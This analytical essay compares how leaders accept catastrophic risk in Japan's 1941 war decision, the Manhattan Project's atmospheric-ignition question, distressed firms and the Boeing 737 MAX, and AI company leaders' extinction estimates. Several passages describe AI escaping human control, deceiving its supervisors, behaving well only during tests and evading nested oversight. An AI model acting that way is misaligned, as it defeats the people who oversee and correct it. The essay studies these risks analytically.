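Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and could not end the war. In July 1941 its troops occupied southern Indochina, which brought them within reach of the oil in the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July in response. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) says that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but officials in the State and Treasury departments refused every Japanese request, and the freeze became a complete embargo. Japan imported 90% of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States, and its stockpile would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption. As a condition of restoring trade, Washington demanded that Japan leave both Indochina and China.

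A small group of ministers and officers made the main decisions, which an Imperial Conference then approved in the Emperor's presence. On 2 July, before the embargo, one of these conferences decided to expand southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

After the freeze, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. In *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton writes that Nagano advised dropping the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington. But the Imperial Conference of 6 September ordered war preparations "under the resolve to risk a war with America", according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*. If diplomacy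 showed no prospect of success by early October, Japan would decide on war. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe, who wanted a settlement, resigned in October. His successor, General Hideki Tojo, and his colleagues set a new deadline of 30 November, and the final decision for war followed on 1 December.

According to a paper written for the September conference, a war with the United States and Britain would be long and an American surrender was almost out of the question. The war might end, however, if great Japanese victories in Southeast Asia or a British surrender changed American opinion. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet and conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Konoe in the autumn of 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. He also predicted that autumn that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times.

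### Why giving way looked worse

Waiting would have made Japan weaker. Its naval tonnage was 70% of the American total in late 1941, and its planners expected the ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Teiichi Suzuki, who directed the national planning board, warned in September that Japan's liquid fuel would run out by the following summer. Tojo said in November that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

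Concessions did not seem to offer a way out either. The September paper argued that the United States would use any temporary peace to grow stronger and then demand more, which is the commitment problem Powell described.

Nagano, who had recommended a settlement in the summer, told the September conference that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and must therefore fight. He considered giving way about as bad as disaster, so his critical risk was close to 100%.

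His conclusion follows from his premise, but the premise is doubtful. If it had submitted, Japan would have lost its recent conquests and remained dependent on American oil. Defeat brought burned cities, two atomic bombs and foreign occupation. Yamamoto's prediction shows that a Japanese leader could foresee at least the fires. It is puzzling that experienced officials treated the two outcomes as equally bad.

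### The loss frame and its rivals

One explanation is that Japan's leaders saw leaving China as a loss, and people take greater risks to avoid losses. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, applies this idea, known as prospect theory, to the army and argues that the army could not accept withdrawal after everything that had happened since Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the Emperor at the conferences, similarly objected that giving in would surrender the gains of several wars all at once, after the people had endured four years of hardship in the war with China.

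Japan's leaders said what they were afraid of losing, so Vieider and Vis's warning about reference points chosen after the fact matters less here. *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* (1997) used transcripts of the leaders' deliberations to test how reference points affected their willingness to take risks.

But Kobayashi's conclusion that war was inevitable goes too far. Nagano had recommended a settlement, and Konoe pursued one until he resigned. Late in 1941 Japan's ambassador in Washington proposed that both countries return to the positions they held before Japan moved into southern Indochina. The heads of the US Army and Navy supported this because it would give them time to strengthen their defences. The Japanese army's attachment to China also cannot fully explain the decision of 2 July, when Japan was still choosing where to expand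 next.

Rivalry between the army and the navy explains some of what the loss frame leaves out. The army regarded war with the United States as the navy's responsibility and had no plan of its own for it. It saw no need to worry about whether Japan could win unless the navy said outright that victory was impossible. Hatashin (2012), in *Japanese organisational decision making in 1941*, argues that the leaders did not really want the war but failed to stop it for organisational and bureaucratic reasons. Kingston, in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's book *Japan 1941*, describes a structure in which nobody felt responsible for starting the war. Such organisational factors may explain Nagano's change of position. Japan's prospects had hardly changed between the freeze and early September, but the two services had agreed on a joint strategy in August. Rivalry explains less well why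 both services refused to leave China.

Record puts more weight on honour, concluding that Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction dictated the decision. Nagano said that surrender without a fight would mean spiritual as well as physical ruin. Honour is hard to separate from a loss frame, since both make submission feel worse than its material consequences alone would. Either can be consistent with careful calculation. Record cites Scott Sagan's view that the decision was rational because the leaders spent months comparing two repugnant alternatives by consistent values.

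Japan's leaders also misjudged the United States. Many thought Americans were too soft and divided to bear a long war. They also assumed that an attack on British and Dutch colonies alone would bring the United States into the war, although Roosevelt might have struggled to persuade Congress. Army planners had favoured a route that bypassed the Philippines at first, but the navy would not leave American forces beside its supply lines. The attack on Pearl Harbor united American opinion behind total war. To the extent that the leaders misjudged the Americans, they knowingly accepted less risk than they ran. However, their own doubts show that misjudgement only partly explains their decision to go to war.

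A mixture of these causes fits the evidence best. Japan's expansion created the confrontation with the United States, and the embargo and the fear of decline made backing down look ruinous. Because responsibility was divided, no one tested whether it would be. Washington could have made backing down less painful by offering concessions, which would have lowered the risk Japan's leaders were willing to take.

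Knowing how Japan's gamble ended affects how historians judge it. Record compares it with Winston Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Germany in 1940, when Britain's only hope was that the United States and the Soviet Union would enter the war. Both did, after blunders by Germany and Japan that Churchill could not have counted on. Had they not, he might be remembered as another leader who ruined his country by refusing to give way.

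### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that the explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen react too, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe, later head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's calculations, which had raised the alarm.

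Teller later studied the question with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report, LA-602, is dated 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, and stayed secret until 1973. They compared the energy that reacting nitrogen would add to very hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away. If the air loses more energy than it gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

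Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists made calculations that deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every direct collision caused a reaction and that all the energy released stayed where it was produced. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Their "safety factor", the ratio of losses to gains, fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of some 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first atomic bombs contained kilograms of it. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, through Compton scattering.

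The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Their safety factor is a ratio of energies under pessimistic assumptions, so it cannot be converted into a probability of disaster.

### Compton's limit

The famous estimate of the chance that the bomb would vaporize the Earth comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if that chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. She also quoted him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

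The number has changed in later retellings. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is ninety times as high, and calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe rejected any such figure. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied there that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". But he had once been more careful, telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, according to Time, that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

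Compton's limit therefore rests on one magazine article, published 14 years after the test, which gives the number in Buck's paraphrase, not in a direct quotation. Compton may well have demanded near-certainty before going ahead, but the evidence for the exact limit is weak.

If the reported figure of three in a million is right, it implies an extreme aversion to extinction. With a critical risk that low, the loss from disaster is about 333,000 times the gain from success, both measured against giving way. Kennedy's reported odds, read as odds of nuclear war, imply a ratio of two at most. Compton also never had to act on his limit, because the calculated chance came out below it. Nobody can know whether he and the army would have abandoned the bomb in the middle of a war if the calculated chance had been ten in a million.

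### Why the project outlasted the German threat

Germany had mostly given up on an atomic bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science. American officials found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the United States detonated the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July.

By then the physicists considered atmospheric ignition impossible, so they had no known risk of extinction to reconsider when the German threat disappeared. Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on ignition before the test. The bomb could still end the war with Japan without an invasion. President Harry Truman also expected it to strengthen his hand with Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after Trinity. The government had by then spent about $2 billion, and stopping just before the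 test would have been hard to defend. Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered.

If scientists had still been unsure in July 1945 whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the case for taking the risk would have been much weaker than in 1942. Abandoning the bomb in 1942 could have meant a Nazi victory, but by July 1945 it would have meant a longer war against Japan, which was already losing. If Compton's values had stayed the same, his limit on acceptable risk should have fallen well below three in a million. The officials in charge still had strong reasons to finish the bomb, none of which depended on the fear of Germany that had started the project.

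### A Compton constant for AI

Engels and colleagues want AI developers to make a similar calculation. They define the Compton constant as the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control, and they estimate it for nested scalable oversight, in which people supervise one AI system, that system supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the most capable. A failure at any level could let the strongest system escape, so the estimate depends on how reliably a weaker system catches misconduct by a stronger one.

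The constant covers only one instance of such oversight, and the total risk grows each time developers repeat it. If each instance had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of keeping control through a hundred of them would be about 37%. Engels and colleagues therefore want to know how often the risk recurs as well as how large it is each time.

Max Tegmark, one of the authors, urged AI companies to do such calculations before releasing all-powerful systems. His own calculations found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the group's work among promising research on the risk of losing control of AI.

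The 90% figure is far less well supported than the result in LA-602. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their test settings are simplified, and suggest making tests more realistic by training models to behave adversarially. The procedure they analyse may also differ from what developers do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of leading AI companies using such oversight protocols in production.

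One objection to the analogy is that physicists could use known laws to calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, while nobody has comparable laws for loss of control over AI. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen reacts, but they could set an upper limit from the approximate size of its nuclei. AI researchers have no similar limit on how well a future system could deceive its supervisors. Tests could also be less reliable for AI than for nitrogen, because a capable system might recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

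The methods do differ, but the physics was less settled in 1942 than the objection suggests. Teller's first calculations contained unjustified assumptions, and the project depended on a colleague with the skill and freedom to find them. An AI company could invite similar scrutiny even if its estimate remained very uncertain. It could publish its assumptions, let outside researchers challenge them, and report a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

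A company would also have to set a limit on the risk it would accept before it saw the calculated risk. In Buck's account, Compton did this, and the result then came out just below his limit. A company with billions of dollars invested in a model would have a strong reason to choose a limit that the model could meet, or to adjust the assumptions until it did.

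## How firms behave when they are losing ground

Whether a company keeps to a safety limit may depend on how well it is doing against its competitors. Management researchers started from two opposite predictions and have studied thousands of firms in other industries that missed their targets or came close to bankruptcy.

### Bolder or more rigid

The management scholar Edward Bowman noticed in 1980 that in most American industries the less profitable companies also had more erratic profits. This surprised him, because investors normally expect a higher return for bearing more risk. He later suggested that troubled companies take bigger risks. Joachim Henkel pointed out in 2009 that part of the pattern may come from how averages and variation are calculated. A company that earns 10% for four years and loses 40% in the fifth has a lower average and more erratic profits than one that earns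 10% every year, even if both took the same risks and the first was unlucky.

Performance-feedback research grew out of the same idea. Managers compare results with a target, usually their own past results or those of similar firms, and look for new and sometimes riskier solutions when results fall short. The target works like the reference point in a loss frame. In James March and Zur Shapira's 1992 model, managers who focus on a target they have missed take more risk to reach it, but managers who focus on the point at which the company would fail become more careful as the company nears it.

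*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) predicts the opposite. It argues that when an organization is threatened, its people take in less information and control passes to fewer of them. The organization then falls back on familiar responses, even when these suit the situation badly. The theory defines a threat as any outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied this definition to a company cutting jobs. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Old Habits Die Hard* that many researchers who cite the theory ignore its assumptions, and that it is still unclear which threats produce rigidity.

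Clark Gilbert's research on newspapers facing the internet suggests that a company can be bold and rigid at once. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarizes his finding that managers who saw a threat released money they would otherwise have held back, but kept more rigidly to their old ways of using it. Rigidity is not necessarily cautious, because a familiar routine can be dangerous in a new situation.

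### How large the effect is

*Unfinished business* (2023) combines 205 studies of performance feedback, with about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. Firms responded more the further they fell below their targets, but the correlation was only −0.076. If these firms were split at the median for performance, about 52% of the worse half would respond more than the typical firm, compared with 48% of the better half. The result agrees with earlier meta-analyses, including *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), which covered 113 studies. Among firms above their targets, some responded more as results improved and others responded less, and the overall relationship was not statistically significant.

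"Response" is also a broad term that covers research spending and changes of strategy as well as risk-taking. A company that opened a new laboratory would therefore count as having responded, whether or not it made anything more dangerous.

Who runs the company may matter more. The correlation was −0.166 in studies that accounted for chief executives' education or specialist background, and −0.078 in the rest. It was weaker in studies that accounted for their time in the job than in those that didn't (−0.059 against −0.110), perhaps because long-serving executives trust their old strategy too much to react. Bonuses and stock options made no detectable difference when firms were below their target. These comparisons are weak evidence about the executives themselves, because the groups of studies may differ in other ways.

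The average firm that misses its target therefore becomes slightly more active, which fits the first prediction. But the effect is so small that knowing a company is behind barely helps predict what it will do next.

### Gambling with the creditors' money

A company has a stronger reason to take risks when it may be unable to pay its debts. Shareholders keep whatever is left after creditors are paid, and they cannot lose more than they invested. Close to bankruptcy, they can therefore gain from a gamble that is bad for the company as a whole, a problem economists call risk-shifting.

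Suppose a company can choose a safe project that pays 105 or a gamble with a 20% chance of paying 200 and an 80% chance of paying 50. The gamble pays 80 on average. The table shows what shareholders receive when the company owes 20 and when it owes 100.

| Debt | Shareholders' payoff from the safe project | Shareholders' average payoff from the gamble | Their critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | 60 | 63% |
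| 100 | 5 | 20 | 95% |

When the firm has little debt, the shareholders refuse a gamble that fails 80% of the time. When it owes 100, they accept the gamble and gain 15 on average, while the creditors lose 40. Debt raises the shareholders' critical risk because the creditors bear most of the loss. The hazard externality has the same structure, except that the public bears most of the loss instead of the creditors.

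Healthy companies usually postpone investment when markets become more uncertain, since waiting lets them learn more. Assaf Eisdorfer reported in 2008 that distressed companies invested more at such times, as they would if their shareholders favored larger gambles.

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found the opposite in 184 American oil and gas companies. He could measure risk directly because these companies report spending on exploration separately from spending on known fields. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, against 4% of their development wells. Companies in the most indebted quarter of the sample put about 25% of their investment into exploration, which was 21.6% below the average share of 32%.

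Companies might borrow more because they already plan to take less risk. Gilje therefore looked at the unexpected collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which pushed some companies much closer to default than others that had started with similar debts. The companies pushed closer to default cut exploration more. In a January 2015 draft, Gilje also reports that companies cut exploration by 23.8% in the year before bankruptcy, although only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

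The two results differ partly because Eisdorfer inferred risk-taking from total investment while Gilje observed which projects companies chose. Pressure from banks probably explains more of the difference. The oil companies that cut risk most had short-term debt, bank loans and strict covenants, the financial conditions a borrower must meet to keep a loan on its original terms. None of the covenants restricted exploration, but a company close to breaking one had to keep its bank satisfied.

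Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2018), in *In the Path of the Storm*, tested this explanation with hurricanes, which weaken companies' finances without warning. After a hurricane, moderately distressed companies shifted towards riskier businesses, mainly by closing safer ones with better prospects, but highly distressed companies did not. Among the moderately distressed companies, those that had kept to their debt covenants took more risk, while those that had broken them took less. Earlier work by the same economists found that Eisdorfer's result came from companies whose creditors had not yet noticed their distress.

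The pattern could also reflect managers becoming careful near the point of failure, as in March and Shapira's model, but the difference between companies that kept their covenants and those that broke them suggests that the banks are the better explanation. Other researchers have found different patterns, including one in which the healthiest and the most distressed firms take the most risk, so the question remains open. Aretz and colleagues also describe a change in American law that made directors consider creditors' interests when a company was in distress. Distressed companies became less volatile afterwards but, oddly, so did healthy ones.

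Creditors have contracts and can act before they lose their money, but aircraft passengers depend on a regulator to act for them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that used about 15% less fuel. Airlines had ordered more than 1,000 by the following summer. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, a design from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and agreed to take 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved the new version, the 737 MAX, in August.

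Boeing earned about $4 billion in 2011 and was nowhere near bankruptcy, so risk-shifting cannot explain how it responded to losing ground to a rival. Much like the newspapers Gilbert studied, it spent heavily on a familiar design.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down, using readings from a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings made MCAS force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that a wrongly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency also contributed to the first crash.

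The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the fullest account of Boeing's decisions in September 2020. They found that competition with the A320neo had put the programme under great pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and Boeing later left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

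The table separates dangers that people at Boeing had noticed from one that they missed.

| Danger | What people at Boeing knew | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots might react too slowly | In 2012 a test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic | Went on assuming about four seconds |
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | An engineer raised the question in 2015 | Kept the single sensor |
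| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most aircraft | Engineers discovered this in 2017 | Scheduled the repair for 2020 |
| A faulty sensor would set off several alarms while MCAS pushed the nose down | Nobody had tested the combination | Learned of it from the crashes |

The National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated MCAS activating by mistake, but without the alarms that a broken sensor would also cause.

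The people in charge did not even know about all the dangers that Boeing's employees had noticed. The chief engineer of the MAX programme, who approved a more powerful version of MCAS, told the committee that he had not known it relied on one sensor. Boeing's safety analysis had rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would correct it in time. The risk of a fatal crash that Boeing's managers knowingly accepted was therefore probably tiny, and much smaller than the actual risk.

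The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was in the same position as the oil companies' banks, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Some of those employees knew about the ten-second test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about it.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it put at 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years. Spread evenly, that risk would give the 350 or so aircraft then in service roughly a 1% chance of another crash within six months. The FAA, a government agency with no competitors, accepted the risk it had estimated and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months later.

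Investigators disagree about how much senior management was to blame. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the Justice Department stated that senior management had not facilitated the deception. The committee put far more blame on management. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

It is also hard to say how much of this resulted from competition. Airbus faced the same rivalry and also put new engines on an old design, but the A320neo had no comparable crashes, so the pressure did not make an unsafe aircraft inevitable. Without the A320neo, though, Boeing would have had more time and less reason to avoid simulator training.

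Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory and a former naval officer, asked in 2018 for a halt to production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. According to his testimony, he told the head of the 737 programme that the military would have stopped for less, and the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. No official investigation attributed the 737 MAX crashes to the factory's problems. Still, this is a rare direct comparison by someone who had worked in both kinds of organization, and he thought the company was more reckless.

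### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People study Boeing's 737 MAX because it ended in disaster, whereas every nuclear crisis since 1945 ended without one. Companies that built safe products under similar pressure attract no congressional inquiry, so the MAX cannot show how often competition makes firms cut safety. Comparing it with the Cuban missile crisis would also make companies look worse than they are.

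The stakes were also far smaller. The oil companies risked bankruptcy, and Boeing risked hundreds of lives at a time. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. AI developers could also learn from an accident on that scale, but nobody could shut down a system that had permanently escaped human control.

Boeing differs most from the AI companies in what the people in charge believed. Amodei has warned that AI might cause a global disaster, whereas no Boeing chief executive had given such a warning about the company's planes, and Boeing's engineers thought pilots could handle an MCAS failure. Boeing's history is good evidence of how a company under pressure can overlook a danger that some of its staff have noticed, but it is almost no evidence about a company whose leader has announced the danger and goes ahead anyway.

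## What AI company leaders say about catastrophe and why they go ahead

Several AI company leaders, including Amodei, have said publicly that their technology might destroy humanity, and some have estimated the probability.

| Speaker | When | Statement | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
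| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI | Reported in 2025 | As high as 20% | AI destroys humanity | None |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | 2025 | "Pretty high" | p(doom) scenarios | None |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | "Undefined" |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Badly made AI causes extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
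| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "Not zero" | Human extinction | None |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |

Amodei gave his figure at a conference in Washington, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he said that he hated the term, and put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. His 25% and 75% add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely. As with Kennedy's odds of war, it is also unclear exactly what event the 25% refers to. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant severe misuse of AI and social destabilisation as well as threats to human existence, so his chance of extinction alone could be well below 25%.

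When Pichai called the risk "pretty high", he meant the risk before anyone responds to it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he was optimistic overall because he expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give very different figures if they expect different responses. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, which collects the statements by Mostaque, Legg and others, objects to single figures for this reason. Someone may give a high figure because he thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or because he thinks people could but won't.

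An estimate depends just as much on which event it covers. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time at 46%. Both figures assume that someone builds such a system. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. That month he also predicted that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers built it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

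Ibrahim and Hubinger are senior employees, but neither runs a company. Ibrahim told Royle (2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*) that anything beyond "not zero" would be a guess. Hubinger was giving a personal view, not an official estimate, and later said the risk from today's models was low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Employees who think the danger is too great can resign but usually can't stop the company, so these figures show what people inside it believe rather than how much risk its chief executive accepts.

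Other leaders give no number or dismiss the risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, does give numbers but calls all such estimates wild guesses. He has said 10% to 20% on some occasions and more than 50% on another.

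After his company released the model Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk also gave an unusual reason for being at ease with the danger. He said that AI would most likely be good, and that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This curiosity makes a disaster slightly less bad for him, so it raises his critical risk even without pressure from competitors.

### "Others would build it anyway"

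AI company leaders usually defend going ahead by pointing to their competitors. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on a private conversation with the head of a leading AI company. The executive, whom Russell did not name, called the competition an arms race that no company could leave and only government regulation could stop.

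Suppose five firms are building similar systems, and together they create a 25% risk of human extinction. If one firm stops, the risk falls to 24%, so that firm's attributable risk is one percentage point. The table continues this invented example until all five have stopped.

| Firms still building | Total risk | Risk removed if one more stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 point |
| 4 | 24% | 2 points |
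| 3 | 22% | 3 points |
| 2 | 19% | 6 points |
| 1 | 13% | 13 points |
| 0 | 0% | – |

While all five firms are building, each can truthfully say that it adds only one point of risk. Those claims add up to 5 of the 25 points, and no firm counts the other 20 as its own. But the firms produce all 25 together, since the risk would disappear if they all stopped. The excuse also weakens as firms leave, until the last one still building is responsible for 13 points.

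Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

The argument changes what a leader's decision to go ahead implies about his values. If stopping would remove the whole 25% risk, going ahead means he thinks extinction is at most three times as bad as his company's participation is good. If stopping would remove only one percentage point, the limit rises to about 100 times. That is a much less reckless judgment, although it still puts a very high value on one company's participation.

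An AI company may add more to the risk of catastrophe than its leaders assume. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In Gan's model, when one lab slowed down on its own, the probability of catastrophe fell by 18 percentage points, partly because its rivals then slowed down too. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for the whole industry to slow down, which makes sense if they believe one company's restraint would achieve little.

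Russell also thinks that chief executives want to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so alone, Market Realist reports. Investors could then appoint a replacement willing to continue, so the argument that "others would build it anyway" would hold even inside the company. This explanation fits Anthropic poorly because outside investors could not outvote its seven co-founders. The co-founders keep just over half of the shareholder votes under the share structure Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock market listing, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

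### A careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to develop AI more safely, and argued that safety research requires advanced models. Some of that research needs a model capable of deceiving people. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Hubinger set out to build a model that deceived its users, to find out which training methods would remove the deception.

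Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company understands the stakes but believes that nobody else will act responsibly and that it must therefore get there first. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes him accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

A careful firm can make the world safer by competing to build AI, even if its own product is very dangerous. Suppose five firms, one of them careful, are equally likely to build the decisive system. The chance of catastrophe is 21% if the careful firm builds it and 26% if any of the others does, so the total risk is 25%. If the careful firm leaves, the total rises to 26%, which makes its attributable risk minus one percentage point.

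Even a leader unwilling to add any chance of catastrophe would keep building if they believed that their company's departure would not make the world safer. If Amodei believes this, his decision to keep building is almost no evidence about his critical risk. His choice would be better evidence if he became convinced that Anthropic's departure would make the world safer.

The result depends on how rivals would behave without the careful firm. If they felt less pressure and their risk fell from 26% to 24%, the firm's departure would lower the total from 25% to 24%. A one-point fall in the rivals' risk would cancel the benefit of staying. But if the rivals relied on the firm's safety research and losing it raised their risk to 28%, the firm's departure would raise the total from 25% to 28%. Nobody has measured either effect.

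Being careful also takes time, which can make a firm less likely to finish first. If the careful firm's chance falls to 10%, its participation lowers the total risk by half a point instead of one. This gives it a reason to hurry, which could reduce the care that justified its participation. Its safety advantage may also be small. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. If the firm in the example had its original chance of finishing first but were only half a point safer than its rivals, staying would lower the total risk by a tenth of a point.

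Each of the five firms may also believe it is more careful than the others. It would then put its own risk at 21% and its rivals' at 26%, and conclude that leaving would make matters worse. But the firms can't all be safer than one another. If every firm's risk is really 26%, none of them reduces the risk by staying, and together they create all of it.

### The benefits and China

Leaders also point to AI's potential benefits. Anthropic's founders wrote in the prospectus for its listing that they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Ibrahim worries both about doing enough to reduce the risks and about making the most of the opportunity, including the search for new treatments for disease.

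Large benefits raise the critical risk by making success more valuable. But they are a weaker argument for building AI quickly, because most of them would still be worth having later. Suppose success is worth 100, never building AI is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −300. At a risk of 25%, building now is no better than never building. A delay that sacrifices 10 of the 100 is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 23%. Waiting could sacrifice more than that, because people may die of diseases that AI would have cured sooner. A delay that sacrifices half the benefits would have to lower the risk below about 14%.

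Fear of China taking the lead makes company leaders reason more like governments. According to CNA, most researchers at Anthropic believe that AI needs "a safe pair of hands" and that without them others would misuse it, with China at an advantage. Vice President JD Vance raised the same fear when an interviewer asked whether the government could stop a dangerous AI. He said that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. In the formula for critical risk, the prospect of Chinese dominance lowers the value of giving way, just as the prospect of defeat does for a state.

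This argument applies to a pause by all American companies. If one of them stopped alone, several American competitors would remain, so China would take the lead only if that company had been far ahead of the others. An individual company therefore needs one of the other arguments to justify taking part.

### Risk imposed on other people

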